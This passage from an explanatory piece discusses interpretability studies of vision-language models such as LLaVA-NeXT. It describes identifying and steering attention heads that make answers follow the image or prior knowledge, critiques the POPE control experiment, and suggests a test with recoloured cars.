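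In each model, Ortu and colleagues identified 20 attention heads that promoted the answer from the picture and 20 that promoted the answer from prior knowledge. They then reduced the first group's attention to the image and increased the second group's attention to the text. In LLaVA-NeXT, this raised the share of answers that followed prior knowledge from 27% to 74%, while the opposite change lowered it to 16%.

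They then reduced the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Accuracy did not change, so they concluded that the model uses these heads when sources conflict rather than for vision in general.

The question format could also explain this result. The model has to name something to complete a sentence, but POPE consists of yes/no questions. Earlier patching studies suggest that visual information for yes/no questions often reaches the final token through the text tokens, so reducing the final token's attention to the image might have little effect on POPE even if the same heads are important for naming objects in ordinary pictures. A closer comparison would use sentence completions about ordinary scenes that cannot be guessed from the text alone, such as "The cat is sitting on the".

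Results from one kind of conflict can extend to another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* repeated its search for heads on 42 of the absurd scenes, with new questions, and found 66 of the 74 heads it had found with recoloured objects. Switching off the heads found with the absurd scenes changed 38–59% of answers based on prior knowledge and 4–14% of answers based on the picture. But both sets of pictures contain conflicts, so these results do not show what the heads do when the picture and prior knowledge agree.

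Objects without a typical colour would help fill this gap. A car can be red or blue without contradicting prior knowledge, so a researcher could recolour one in the same way as the banana, switch off the heads found with the banana, and ask the model for the car's colour. If accuracy fell, the heads would matter for reading colour in general. If it did not, their role would probably be limited to conflicts.
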